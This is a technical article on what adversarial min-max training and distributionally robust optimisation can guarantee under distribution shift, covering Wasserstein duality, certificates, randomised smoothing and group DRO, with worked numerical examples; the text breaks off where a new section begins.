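# What adversarial min-max training guarantees outside the training distribution

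## The min-max objective and what counts as outside the training distribution

Adversarial min-max training fits a machine-learning model to the worst cases an opponent can find, instead of to average cases. The opponent, usually an algorithm, alters training examples or changes how often each kind appears to raise the model's error, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce it. The idea predates machine learning. In the 1930s and 1940s, Abraham Wald studied statistical decisions that minimise the maximum risk, and in 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the development from Scarf's problem to present-day work on neural networks.

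### Ordinary training and its assumption

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that give the lowest average loss on the training data. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. For n examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

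A low average loss on training data is useful only if it predicts a low average loss on new data. That prediction assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes as a fundamental assumption of traditional learning algorithms. If the assumption holds, the two averages should be close, given enough training examples and a model that has not simply memorised them.

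Deployment often breaks the assumption. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets from settings such as hospitals, satellite imaging and wildlife monitoring, and ordinary training did substantially worse on the shifted test data in every one. The benchmark excluded datasets whose shift caused no appreciable drop, so the result shows that the problem is real but gives little evidence of how common it is. A deliberate opponent can do far more damage. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack altered the pixels.

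### Two objectives

The min-max objective comes in two forms. The pointwise form lets the opponent alter each input separately:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\text{loss}(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

P₀ is the training distribution, 𝔼 is the average, δ is the alteration and Δ is the set of allowed alterations. For images, Δ commonly contains every alteration that changes each pixel by at most ε. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, the opponent's search for the worst case. The correct answer y stays fixed, so the objective is suitable only if no allowed alteration turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

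In the distributional form the opponent picks a whole distribution instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\text{loss}(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The uncertainty set 𝒰 contains the distributions the opponent can choose from, so its shape determines which failures training can guard against. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) contrasts two common shapes. Sets built from f-divergences, which compare the probabilities two distributions give to the same events, suit cases where the support (the region of inputs with positive probability) stays fixed. With such a set, the opponent can make rare photographs common but cannot add new ones. Sets built from the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one distribution's probability onto another, also include distributions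 with a different support. Sinha and his co-authors say that this allows robustness to unseen data "in a sense". The robustness is limited because the average cost of moving probability to the new inputs must stay within the bound that defines the set.

The two forms are closely related. The pointwise form lets the adversary move each image by at most ε. A Wasserstein set limits only the average movement, so the adversary can leave 99 images unchanged and move the hundredth a long way.

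### One training step

Mądry and colleagues introduced the standard method of adversarial training. Earlier work had mostly used a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which they replaced with a multi-step search, projected gradient ascent. (They call it projected gradient descent because they describe it as descent on the negative loss.) Each training step works as follows.

1. Sample a batch of training examples.
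2. For each example, start from a random point within the allowed region. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and return any pixel that has left the allowed region to its edge. Repeat several times.
3. Update θ to lower the loss on the altered examples, exactly as ordinary training would on the originals.

In symbols, the second step repeats

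$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta; x^t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, the operation that returns a point to the allowed region. Take a pixel with value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 and steps of size 2. If the search starts at 103 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, the pixel goes to 105, to 107, and then to 108, since 109 lies outside the limit. These are the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with seven steps per image. Seven steps of search need seven extra gradient computations for every update of the model, which is why adversarial training is expensive.

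The third step needs justification because lowering the loss at one bad point could in principle raise it at another. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at a true maximiser of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, because their loss is not differentiable everywhere and the search finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps but report that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

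### Nearby, reweighted and unseen inputs

"Outside the training distribution" covers at least three situations. The running example here is the wildlife-camera dataset in the collection by Koh and colleagues, which has about 203,000 photographs from 323 cameras. The task is to name the animal species.

*Nearby inputs* are training inputs with small changes, such as a photograph of a deer from one of the training cameras with each pixel shifted by up to 8 levels. A person still sees the same deer. The pointwise objective addresses this case directly.

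*Reweighted inputs* are the same kinds of input as in training, but in different proportions. Suppose that 90% of the training photographs were taken by day and 10% at night, and that the model errs on 5% of the day photographs and 40% of the night ones. Its average error is 8.5%. If 60% of the photographs in a new survey were taken at night, the average error rises to 26%, even though the training set included both kinds. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. They write the training distribution as a mixture of domains with fixed weights, and let the test distribution weight those same domains differently. In a real example from their collection, a classifier of land use in satellite images scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa.

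*Unseen inputs* lie outside the support of the training distribution. In the camera example, the model now receives pictures from a new site with different vegetation, lighting and angle of view. Koh and colleagues call this task domain generalisation, and define it as having no domain in common between training and test. The training data contain no direct evidence about the right answers for these inputs. Any theorem about them must therefore rely on an added assumption, such as that the loss changes only slowly as an input moves away from familiar ones.

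Adhikarla and colleagues make nearly the same division (adversarial, subgroup and unseen shifts) and treat the three as building blocks of more complicated shifts. The boundaries are not sharp. A carefully altered deer photograph probably lies outside the support too, since no camera would produce that exact pattern of noise, and a site that contributed five of 200,000 pictures is almost absent from the training data. All three can also occur as covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. They still need separate names, because success on one does not imply success on another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruptions but fail when the pictures come from a different dataset.

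### The inequality behind the guarantees

Nearly every guarantee for the distributional objective starts from one line. If the deployment distribution Q belongs to the uncertainty set 𝒰, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{loss}(\theta; x, y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{loss}(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

This follows because no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. In the camera example, if 𝒰 contains every mixture of day and night, the worst mixture is all night, with an error of 40%. The new survey's error of 26% is below that.

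The inequality holds for any θ, including one from ordinary training. Min-max training makes the right-hand side smaller. If it cut the night error to 15% while the day error rose to 8%, the bound would fall from 40% to 15%, and the average error on the original mixture would rise only from 8.5% to 8.7%. These figures are invented, and real trade-offs are often worse. On CIFAR-10, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

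To turn the inequality into a useful promise about a deployed model takes four further conditions.

The inequality gives a guarantee only if Q lies in the uncertainty set 𝒰. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network held up well to that limit but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. Enlarging the set does not always help, because an opponent that may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can succeed. For nearby inputs, an engineer can choose ε and state it, but for deployment in a changing world, training data cannot verify that Q will lie in 𝒰.

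The guarantee also requires solving the inner maximisation. If the search stops short of the maximum, the loss it finds is not an upper bound on the loss from other allowed alterations. Sinha and his co-authors show that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Mądry and colleagues offer reassuring experimental evidence. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They note that this does not rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss. Their results also depend on how thorough the search is. The same CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Each figure is an upper bound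 on the network's true worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could lower it.

The sample must also be large enough. Training uses a finite sample in place of P₀, and the set around that sample must be wide enough to contain P₀. Kuhn and colleagues give the basic theorem that if the set contains P₀ with probability at least 1 − η, then with at least that probability the inequality holds for all candidate models at once. They also show that for Wasserstein sets, when inputs have d > 2 dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for a sample of size N. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so no conceivable dataset would be large enough to give a generic bound of this type for raw images. Special structure can reduce the data needed. For linear prediction models,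 for example, the rate improves to N^(−1/2), whatever the dimension.

Finally, the loss has to measure what people want from the model. Training usually minimises a smooth substitute for error, and the two can move in opposite directions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a network whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse. The gap between the loss and people's goals for the model is wider still. Even if the first three conditions hold, a bound on the loss for misnaming animals guarantees nothing about anything that loss doesn't measure.

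Even with all four in place, the bound limits only the average loss. An average loss of 0.01 still allows one photograph in a thousand to have a loss of 10.

### Confidence, regret and kinds of evidence

Confidence matters as well as accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, because a model that fails on images from a new camera does less harm if its wrong predictions have low confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a model classifies 100 animals with confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right, then classifies another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the expected calibration error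 is 0.1.

A model can be well calibrated without having learned anything. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) points out that uniform random guessing on a balanced test set yields a calibration error near zero. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Guo and colleagues found the large networks of their day markedly overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families are both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration also depends on the data distribution as well as the model. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues tested assume that the data used to adjust confidence and the data used to test it come from the same distribution, so a good calibration score on the old cameras is weak evidence about calibration on a new one.

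A model's regret under a distribution is its average loss minus the lowest average loss any available model could reach under that distribution.

A guarantee, unlike a measured tendency, is proved from stated assumptions. It has the form "for every choice in this set, the loss is at most this much", and such a bound computed for a particular model is called a certificate. A measured tendency is a result observed with certain models, test sets and attacks. The 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is a measured tendency, even though Mądry and colleagues frame their approach around guarantees. Their objective describes a guarantee, and their experiments show how far a heuristic search got towards it. Measured tendencies can still be the better guide in practice, since they may cover inputs that no tractable set contains.

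Three families of method build on the min-max objective, and they differ in what the opponent is and what it maximises. In robust optimisation, the family described so far, the opponent is a search over a set that someone has specified. In games between two learned models, the opponent is a second model that trains alongside the first. The theory concerns the equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Nobody specifies the uncertainty set in advance, so what matters is coverage, the extent to which the opponent's choices include the situations met after training. Minimax regret keeps an opponent but has it maximise regret instead of loss. This change matters most when some situations are impossible to solve. A maze with no exit gives every agent the greatest possible loss, so an opponent that maximises loss could keep producing such mazes, from which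 the agent learns nothing. Regret in such a maze is zero because no agent could do better, so an opponent that maximises regret has to look for mazes that some agent could solve and this one does not.

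## Theorems on error when the data shift by a bounded distance

The Wasserstein distance between the training distribution P₀ and another distribution P is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving one onto the other. If a cost function c(z, z₀) sets the price of carrying one unit of probability from z₀ to z, the formal definition is

$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z_0)\sim M}\big[c(z,z_0)\big],$$

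where M ranges over all plans that start from P₀ and end at P. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of P₀. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes the radius as a transportation budget. Because the budget limits only the total cost, the opponent can spend it on carrying a little probability to places where P₀ has none, so the ball can contain inputs beyond the support.

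The cost function determines which changes to the data count as small. For classification, Sinha and colleagues use the squared distance between two inputs and assign an infinite cost to changing the correct answer. An altered photograph therefore keeps its old label, even if the deer in it has become a fox. The share of each class also stays fixed, so a new wildlife survey with twice the proportion of deer would be at infinite distance from the training data, even if every photograph in it looked familiar.

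### Duality

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can search it directly for the worst one. A duality theorem replaces that search with a separate, smaller search around each training example. For a continuous loss and a continuous cost, it states that

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{loss}(\theta;z)\big]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]\Big\},$$

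$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\text{loss}(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues take the result from earlier work by Blanchet and Murthy and add their own proof for convex costs. The opponent now incurs a penalty of γ for each unit of transport cost, instead of having a fixed limit on the total, and φ is the highest loss it can reach from z₀ once the penalty is subtracted.

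Half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a plan moves the data at an average cost of at most ρ. The average loss after the move equals the average of loss(z) − γc(z, z₀), plus γ times the average cost. The first term is at most the average of φ, and the second is at most γρ. The average of φ plus γρ is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every γ ≥ 0. The harder half of the theorem shows that the best γ makes this bound equal to the worst-case loss.

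### A worked example

Suppose half the training data are at +1 and half at −1, the loss is z²/2, and the cost is (z − z₀)². The average training loss is then 0.50.

At a price γ above 1/2, the opponent facing a point at +1 maximises z²/2 − γ(z − 1)². The best move is to z = 2γ/(2γ − 1), and the loss net of payment is γ/(2γ − 1). The point at −1 gives the same value by symmetry. The upper bound is then

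$$\gamma\rho+\frac{\gamma}{2\gamma-1},$$

which is smallest at γ = (1 + 1/√ρ)/2, where it equals (1 + √ρ)²/2.

With a radius of 0.04, a penalty of 3 gives the tightest bound. The opponent moves every point outwards to ±1.2, and the worst-case average loss is 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72. A penalty of 2 gives a valid but looser bound of 0.75.

The same radius of 0.04 also covers a very different shift, in which 1% of the points move outwards by 2, to ±3. The transport cost is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, and the average loss rises only to 0.54, below 0.72. The ball therefore includes distributions with points well outside the original support, but the bound only loosely limits the loss at those points, which is 4.5 each in this example.

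If all the data move to ±3, the distance from the training distribution is 4, a hundred times the radius, so the bound of 0.72 does not apply. The average loss is 4.5. A radius of 4 would cover the shift, but the formula then gives a bound of (1 + 2)²/2 = 4.5, which is correct but too large to be reassuring. The wildlife classifier at a new site is closer to this case than to the 1% case, since every photograph it receives has an unfamiliar background.

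Linear regression gives the same formula in a more familiar setting. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, consider a model that predicts y as a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights θ, and show that its worst-case squared error is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}+\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert\Big)^2.$$

Their ε measures distance and ρ measures squared distance, so ε = √ρ. Setting y to 0 and the single weight to 1, then halving the result, recovers the formula above. Large weights increase the worst-case error because they amplify any movement of the inputs. For example, at ε = 0.2, a model with a mean squared error of 1 has a worst-case error of 1.44 if its weights have size 1, and 2.56 if they have size 3.

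Min-max training shrinks the weights. Suppose y equals x plus noise, with both x and the noise having mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, with an error of 1.00 and a worst-case error of 1.44. Minimising the worst case gives a slope of about 0.80, with an ordinary error of 1.04 and a worst-case error of 1.39. More data would not remove this trade-off, since both slopes are calculated from the exact training distribution. The trade-off is not universal. Mehrabi and colleagues also study two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and find that one linear classifier minimises both the standard and the worst-case error when the opponent's movements are measured in Euclidean distance.

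### When the opponent's search is solvable

The example was easy because its inner problem has a single peak. With a penalty weight of 3, the function z²/2 − 3(z − 1)² curves downwards everywhere, so a search that always climbs will reach the maximum. With a penalty weight of 0.4, the function curves upwards and has no maximum.

Sinha and colleagues build their training method on this observation. They call a loss smooth if its gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L. When γ exceeds L, subtracting γ times a sufficiently curved cost, such as the squared distance, from the loss makes the inner problem strongly concave, so gradient ascent converges quickly to the unique maximum.

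Their algorithm fixes γ instead of choosing ρ in advance. At each step it draws a training example, moves from that example towards the point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty that rises with distance, and updates the model to lower the loss at the point it reaches. This closely resembles the projected search of Mądry and colleagues, but it penalizes distance instead of capping it at ε. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. For a smooth loss and a large enough γ, the method approaches a stationary point of the worst-case objective, where small changes to the parameters no longer help, and small errors in the inner search do only limited harm. A stationary point need not be the best model, but the bound still holds, because it applies to any θ.

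The radius is calculated at the end, as the average squared distance that the opponent moved the training points. The bound is tightest at this radius. In the worked example, a penalty weight of 3 leads to moves of 0.2 and therefore a radius of 0.04.

Networks built from rectified linear units fall outside this theory because their loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration for these networks is NP-hard, using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Following earlier work by Katz and colleagues, they show how to choose a network's weights so that its loss can exceed a given threshold exactly when the conditions have a solution. A fast exact method for finding the worst input would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists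 believe is impossible. The proof shows that the search is hard for some weights, which may not include those that training produces. The search could be easier in practice, but nobody can rely on that for a guarantee.

The theory applies again if the kinked units are replaced with smooth ones, such as exponential linear units, but only when the penalty γ is large, which means a small radius. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found that the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images with their main setting. When they halved γ to train against larger shifts, it was not concave for over 10%, and they acknowledge that their method then becomes a heuristic like the others. The computation is reliable for small radii, but these are the least likely to include a new hospital or a new camera site.

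### From the sample to the population

The duality formula contains an average over P₀, but the engineer only has n training examples. Sinha and colleagues bridge the gap with a certificate. If the loss never exceeds some fixed ceiling, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the training data,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

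Taking t = 3 gives about 95% confidence. The inequality holds for all models, radii and distance penalties at once, so an engineer can choose which radius to report after seeing the trained model.

The last term accounts for sampling error and is the weak point of the bound. For a loss that changes at a limited rate with the parameters, this term grows in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) ≈ 4.1, before multiplying by constants that depend on the largest possible loss. By comparison, random guessing among ten digits has a cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) of 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and the certificates they plot omit this term.

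Duality applies to any distribution, including the one that puts equal weight on each example in a held-out test set. Computing φ for those examples therefore gives a rigorous bound, with no sampling term, on the average loss under every shift of the test set within the radius. The bound covers only perturbations of those labelled examples and does not measure how well they represent the population.

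### Exact bounds and what they assume

The older way to get a guarantee without an error term is to make the ball around the sample wide enough to contain P₀, but the radius this requires shrinks only at the slow n^(−1/d) rate from the previous section. For 10,000 colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, n^(−1/d) is 0.997, compared with 1 for a single photograph.

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) avoids this. It requires only that the worst-case loss over the ball be at least as large as the true loss for every model under consideration, not that the ball contain P₀. The paper proves that a radius proportional to 1/√n achieves this, which is 0.01 for the same 10,000 photographs, up to a constant. The bound is exact in the sense that the computable worst-case loss is itself an upper bound on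 the true loss, with no ε_n to add.

Their theorem also covers shifts between training and deployment. In their notation ρ is a distance and not a squared distance, and sampling error uses up an amount ρₙ that shrinks like 1/√n. With high probability, the worst-case loss computed from the sample bounds the true loss under every distribution Q with

$$W_2^2(P_0,Q)\le\rho\,(\rho-\rho_n).$$

If ρ is 0.3 and ρₙ is 0.1, the guarantee covers squared distances up to 0.06, or distances up to about 0.24. The same radius has to account for both the finite sample and the shift, so more data leaves more of it for the shift.

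The bound also becomes uninformative when the radius is too large. Beyond what Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius, the opponent can move all the data to the inputs where the loss is highest for at least one model in the class. The bound for that model then equals its largest possible loss, whatever the training data were. In the worked example, if inputs must lie between −3 and 3, the loss is highest at the two ends. Moving all the data there takes a radius of 4, so every radius from 4 upwards gives the same bound of 4.5.

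Azizian and colleagues assume bounded inputs, twice-differentiable losses and a squared Euclidean transport cost. Le and Malick's *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) drops the last two assumptions. Its theorem covers losses that are not differentiable everywhere, including those of networks with rectified linear units, and almost any continuous transport cost. It also allows a finite transport cost for changing a label, so a survey with more deer can be a finite distance from the training distribution. The theorem still requires bounded inputs and a class of models that is not too complex.

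Le and Malick give an explicit formula for the smallest sample that their theorem allows, and that sample can be large. It depends on the largest possible loss, the complexity of the model class, the critical radius, and a constant λ that reflects how strongly the budget restrains the opponent. Suppose the largest loss, the complexity and λ all equal 1 and the critical radius equals 4, which are invented but mild values. At 95% confidence, the formula then gives a minimum of about 161,000 examples, and the radius has to be at least 0.73. A smaller λ raises the required sample size steeply. In general, λ and the critical radius depend on the true distribution, so an engineer cannot calculate them directly from the data, though Le and Malick derive estimates for linear and logistic regression.

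A second difficulty is that Le and Malick's theorem bounds the true loss by the exact worst-case loss over the ball, which is NP-hard to compute for rectified linear networks. Sinha and colleagues can compute their bound, but only for smooth networks and small radii, while Le and Malick's theorem covers the networks and radii that people want to use.

### How large a budget training needs

The split between sampling error and shift raises the question of whether a model that must withstand alterations of size ε on test data should be trained with a budget of ε or a larger one.

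Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, started from an observed failure called robust overfitting. After a certain point in adversarial training, robustness on the training data keeps improving while robustness on test data gets worse. They attribute much of this to the opponent ignoring sampling error. Their remedy gives it two budgets. It may move the sample by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, and then reweight the result by up to γ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ in the probabilities they assign. (This γ is a budget, not a price.)

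In their main theorem, they prove that training with a movement budget of ε + σ, for any positive σ, with high probability bounds the test loss under alterations of size ε. They conclude that robustness on test data typically needs a larger budget in training, and warn that too large a budget may hurt performance on unaltered data. They prove only that the larger budget is sufficient, not that a budget of ε must fail.

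The probability in the theorem is also less reassuring than it looks. It is

$$1-e^{-n\gamma}\left(\frac{4}{\delta}\right)^{m},$$

where δ shrinks with σ, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set of possible inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Estimates for CIFAR-10 put the number near 26. Even so, halving the radius of the balls in 26 dimensions multiplies their number by about 2²⁶, or 67 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. To compensate, γ would have to be so large that the opponent could place nearly all the weight on the worst input. The theorem explains why some extra budget makes sense, but it is a poor source for the actual number.

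Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bring the theory closer to the training methods that people use. The pointwise attack of Mądry and colleagues corresponds to a cost of zero for moves up to a fixed distance and infinity beyond it. Some later methods soften that wall, so that an example may leave the permitted region at a charge if an especially damaging input lies just outside. Earlier guarantees did not cover such costs. Birrell and Shen show that the best achievable worst-case loss on the sample is close to the best achievable one on the population, in both directions. For each direction, the chance that the gap exceeds a complexity term by more than a further ε is at most

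$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2 n}{\beta^2}\right),$$

where β is the loss ceiling. With 50,000 examples, a ceiling of 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.00005. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore sits in the complexity term, which again depends on the class of models.

Their bounds suit a ball whose size stays fixed as data accumulate, which an engineer who expects an attack or a shift would want. They also extend to sets that combine moving inputs with reweighting them, but only for classification. More data brings the computed worst case closer to the true worst case over the chosen ball, but does not make the ball more likely to contain the deployment distribution.

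### Certificates for a single input

A bound on average loss does not bound the loss on any particular photograph. Randomised smoothing gives a narrower guarantee about individual inputs, and it works for any classifier, including large networks that are not differentiable everywhere. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the idea to 2019 work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues.

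The method replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed one. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel many times over, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose f answers "deer" on a share p of the noisy copies. An altered image x̃ at Euclidean distance r has its own cloud of noisy copies, and for small r the two clouds largely overlap. No classifier can treat two overlapping clouds very differently. In the worst case, f still answers "deer" on at least a share

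$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

of the copies of x̃, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As long as this share stays above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change.

With σ = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, the share is still at least 75% at distance 0.3. This lower bound falls to one half at distance 0.64, which is the certified radius. An opponent who spread that distance evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image could change each by about 3 levels out of 255. The limit of 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues used allows a distance of up to 1.74.

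In practice, nobody knows p exactly. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes the usual procedure of estimating the shares from a finite number of noisy copies and using confidence bounds in place of the true values. If all 1,000 copies are classified as "deer", the true share is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 1.23. Even unanimous answers therefore certify only a limited radius, and the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.

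Smoothing avoids the NP-hardness result because it does not search for the worst alteration of f. It certifies a different function, the smoothed classifier, whose behaviour the noise makes predictable. The noise also reduces accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that more noise can enlarge the radius but can also erase the information that distinguishes one class from another.

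The proof does not use the training distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bounds hold for any model architecture and any value of x. They apply equally to a photograph from a new continent and one from the training set. In that respect, the guarantees from smoothing extend further outside the training distribution than those over any Wasserstein ball.

At the new site, the theorem gives only a limited guarantee. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) defines a certificate as a guarantee that the model predicts the same class for every alteration within the allowed set. That class need not be correct. If the new site has badgers and the classifier has never seen one, it may label 90% of the noisy copies of a badger image "deer". The theorem then guarantees the label "deer" for every image within a distance of 0.64 of the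 original. A classifier that labels everything "deer" gets the largest certificate available on every input. An engineer can count the predictions that are both certified and correct on a labelled test set, but that count describes the test distribution and does not guarantee anything about the new site.

### Who chooses the radius

In every Wasserstein theorem above, the user must choose the radius, either directly or through the penalty γ. Statistics can help set the part of the radius that covers sampling error, because the sample size is known, but the part that covers a shift is a judgement about the future. Azizian and colleagues, and later Le and Malick, end by calling for better ways to select the radius.

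Other papers handle the problem by assumption. *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (2026), which applies the method to sorting data into groups, formally assumes that the true distribution lies in the ball. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses a model to predict the radius from features of the dataset. Its guarantee holds with 95% probability if the predicted radius exceeds the true distance with 95% probability. That condition concerns unseen data, and a radius learned from past datasets is trustworthy only if the next dataset resembles them.

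A pilot sample from the new setting is of limited help in measuring the shift. In high dimensions, even two modest samples from the same distribution lie far apart in Wasserstein distance, so the measured distance between old and new photographs reflects sampling error as well as real shift. We also cannot tell from unlabelled photographs whether the relation between image and species has changed.

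Choosing the transport cost is a separate problem, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of difficulty. Moving a camera slightly can change thousands of pixel values without making the deer harder to recognise, while altering a few pixels can make a network misclassify the image. An engineer preparing the wildlife classifier for a new site can approximate the bound for any radius on the list, but cannot know which radius the site requires without labelled photographs from there.

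## Theorems on error when known groups are reweighted

An engineer may expect a new site to have the same kinds of photograph as the old ones, but in different proportions. The opponent then changes how much each photograph counts towards the average loss, without needing to alter the photographs themselves. Its budget limits how uneven these weights can be.

### Weights on examples and weights on groups

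An f-divergence measures how uneven the weights are. The weight of an example z is r(z), its probability under the new distribution Q divided by its probability under the training distribution P₀. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

$$D_f(Q,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[f(r(z))\big].$$

The uncertainty set contains every Q with a divergence of at most δ. The worst-case loss is the highest average of r(z) × loss(θ; z) that the allowed weights can produce. Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, which is easier to compute by hand. For example, raising the share of night photographs from 10% to 60% gives them a weight of 6 and the day photographs a weight of 0.44, so the Pearson divergence is 2.78. With δ = 0.5, the opponent could raise the night share only to about 31%.

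Weights multiply probabilities, so an input with probability zero stays at zero, and the adversary can only shift weight among examples already in the dataset.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, gives the opponent one weight per group instead of one per example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that every training example carries a group label and let the opponent choose any mixture of the groups:

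$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

L_g is the average loss on group g, and the proportions q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. Groups can be defined by anything recorded in the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they had, because the proportion of patients in each group may change as clinical practice evolves. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training prompts by difficulty.

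No mixture of the groups has a higher loss than the worst single group, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that this relies on the loss being an average over examples, which makes it linear in the group proportions.

Suppose that two groups make up 95% and 5% of the training data. Model A has losses of 0.05 and 0.60 on them, for an average of 0.0775, and model B has losses of 0.12 and 0.15, for an average of 0.1215. Ordinary training selects A for its lower average loss, but group DRO selects B because its loss is at most 0.15 on any mixture of the two groups, while A's can reach 0.60. Neither limit applies to a third group, so these guarantees cover the reweighted inputs of the first section but not the unseen ones. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes group DRO as interpolating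 between the training groups.

### When the opponent can reweight every example

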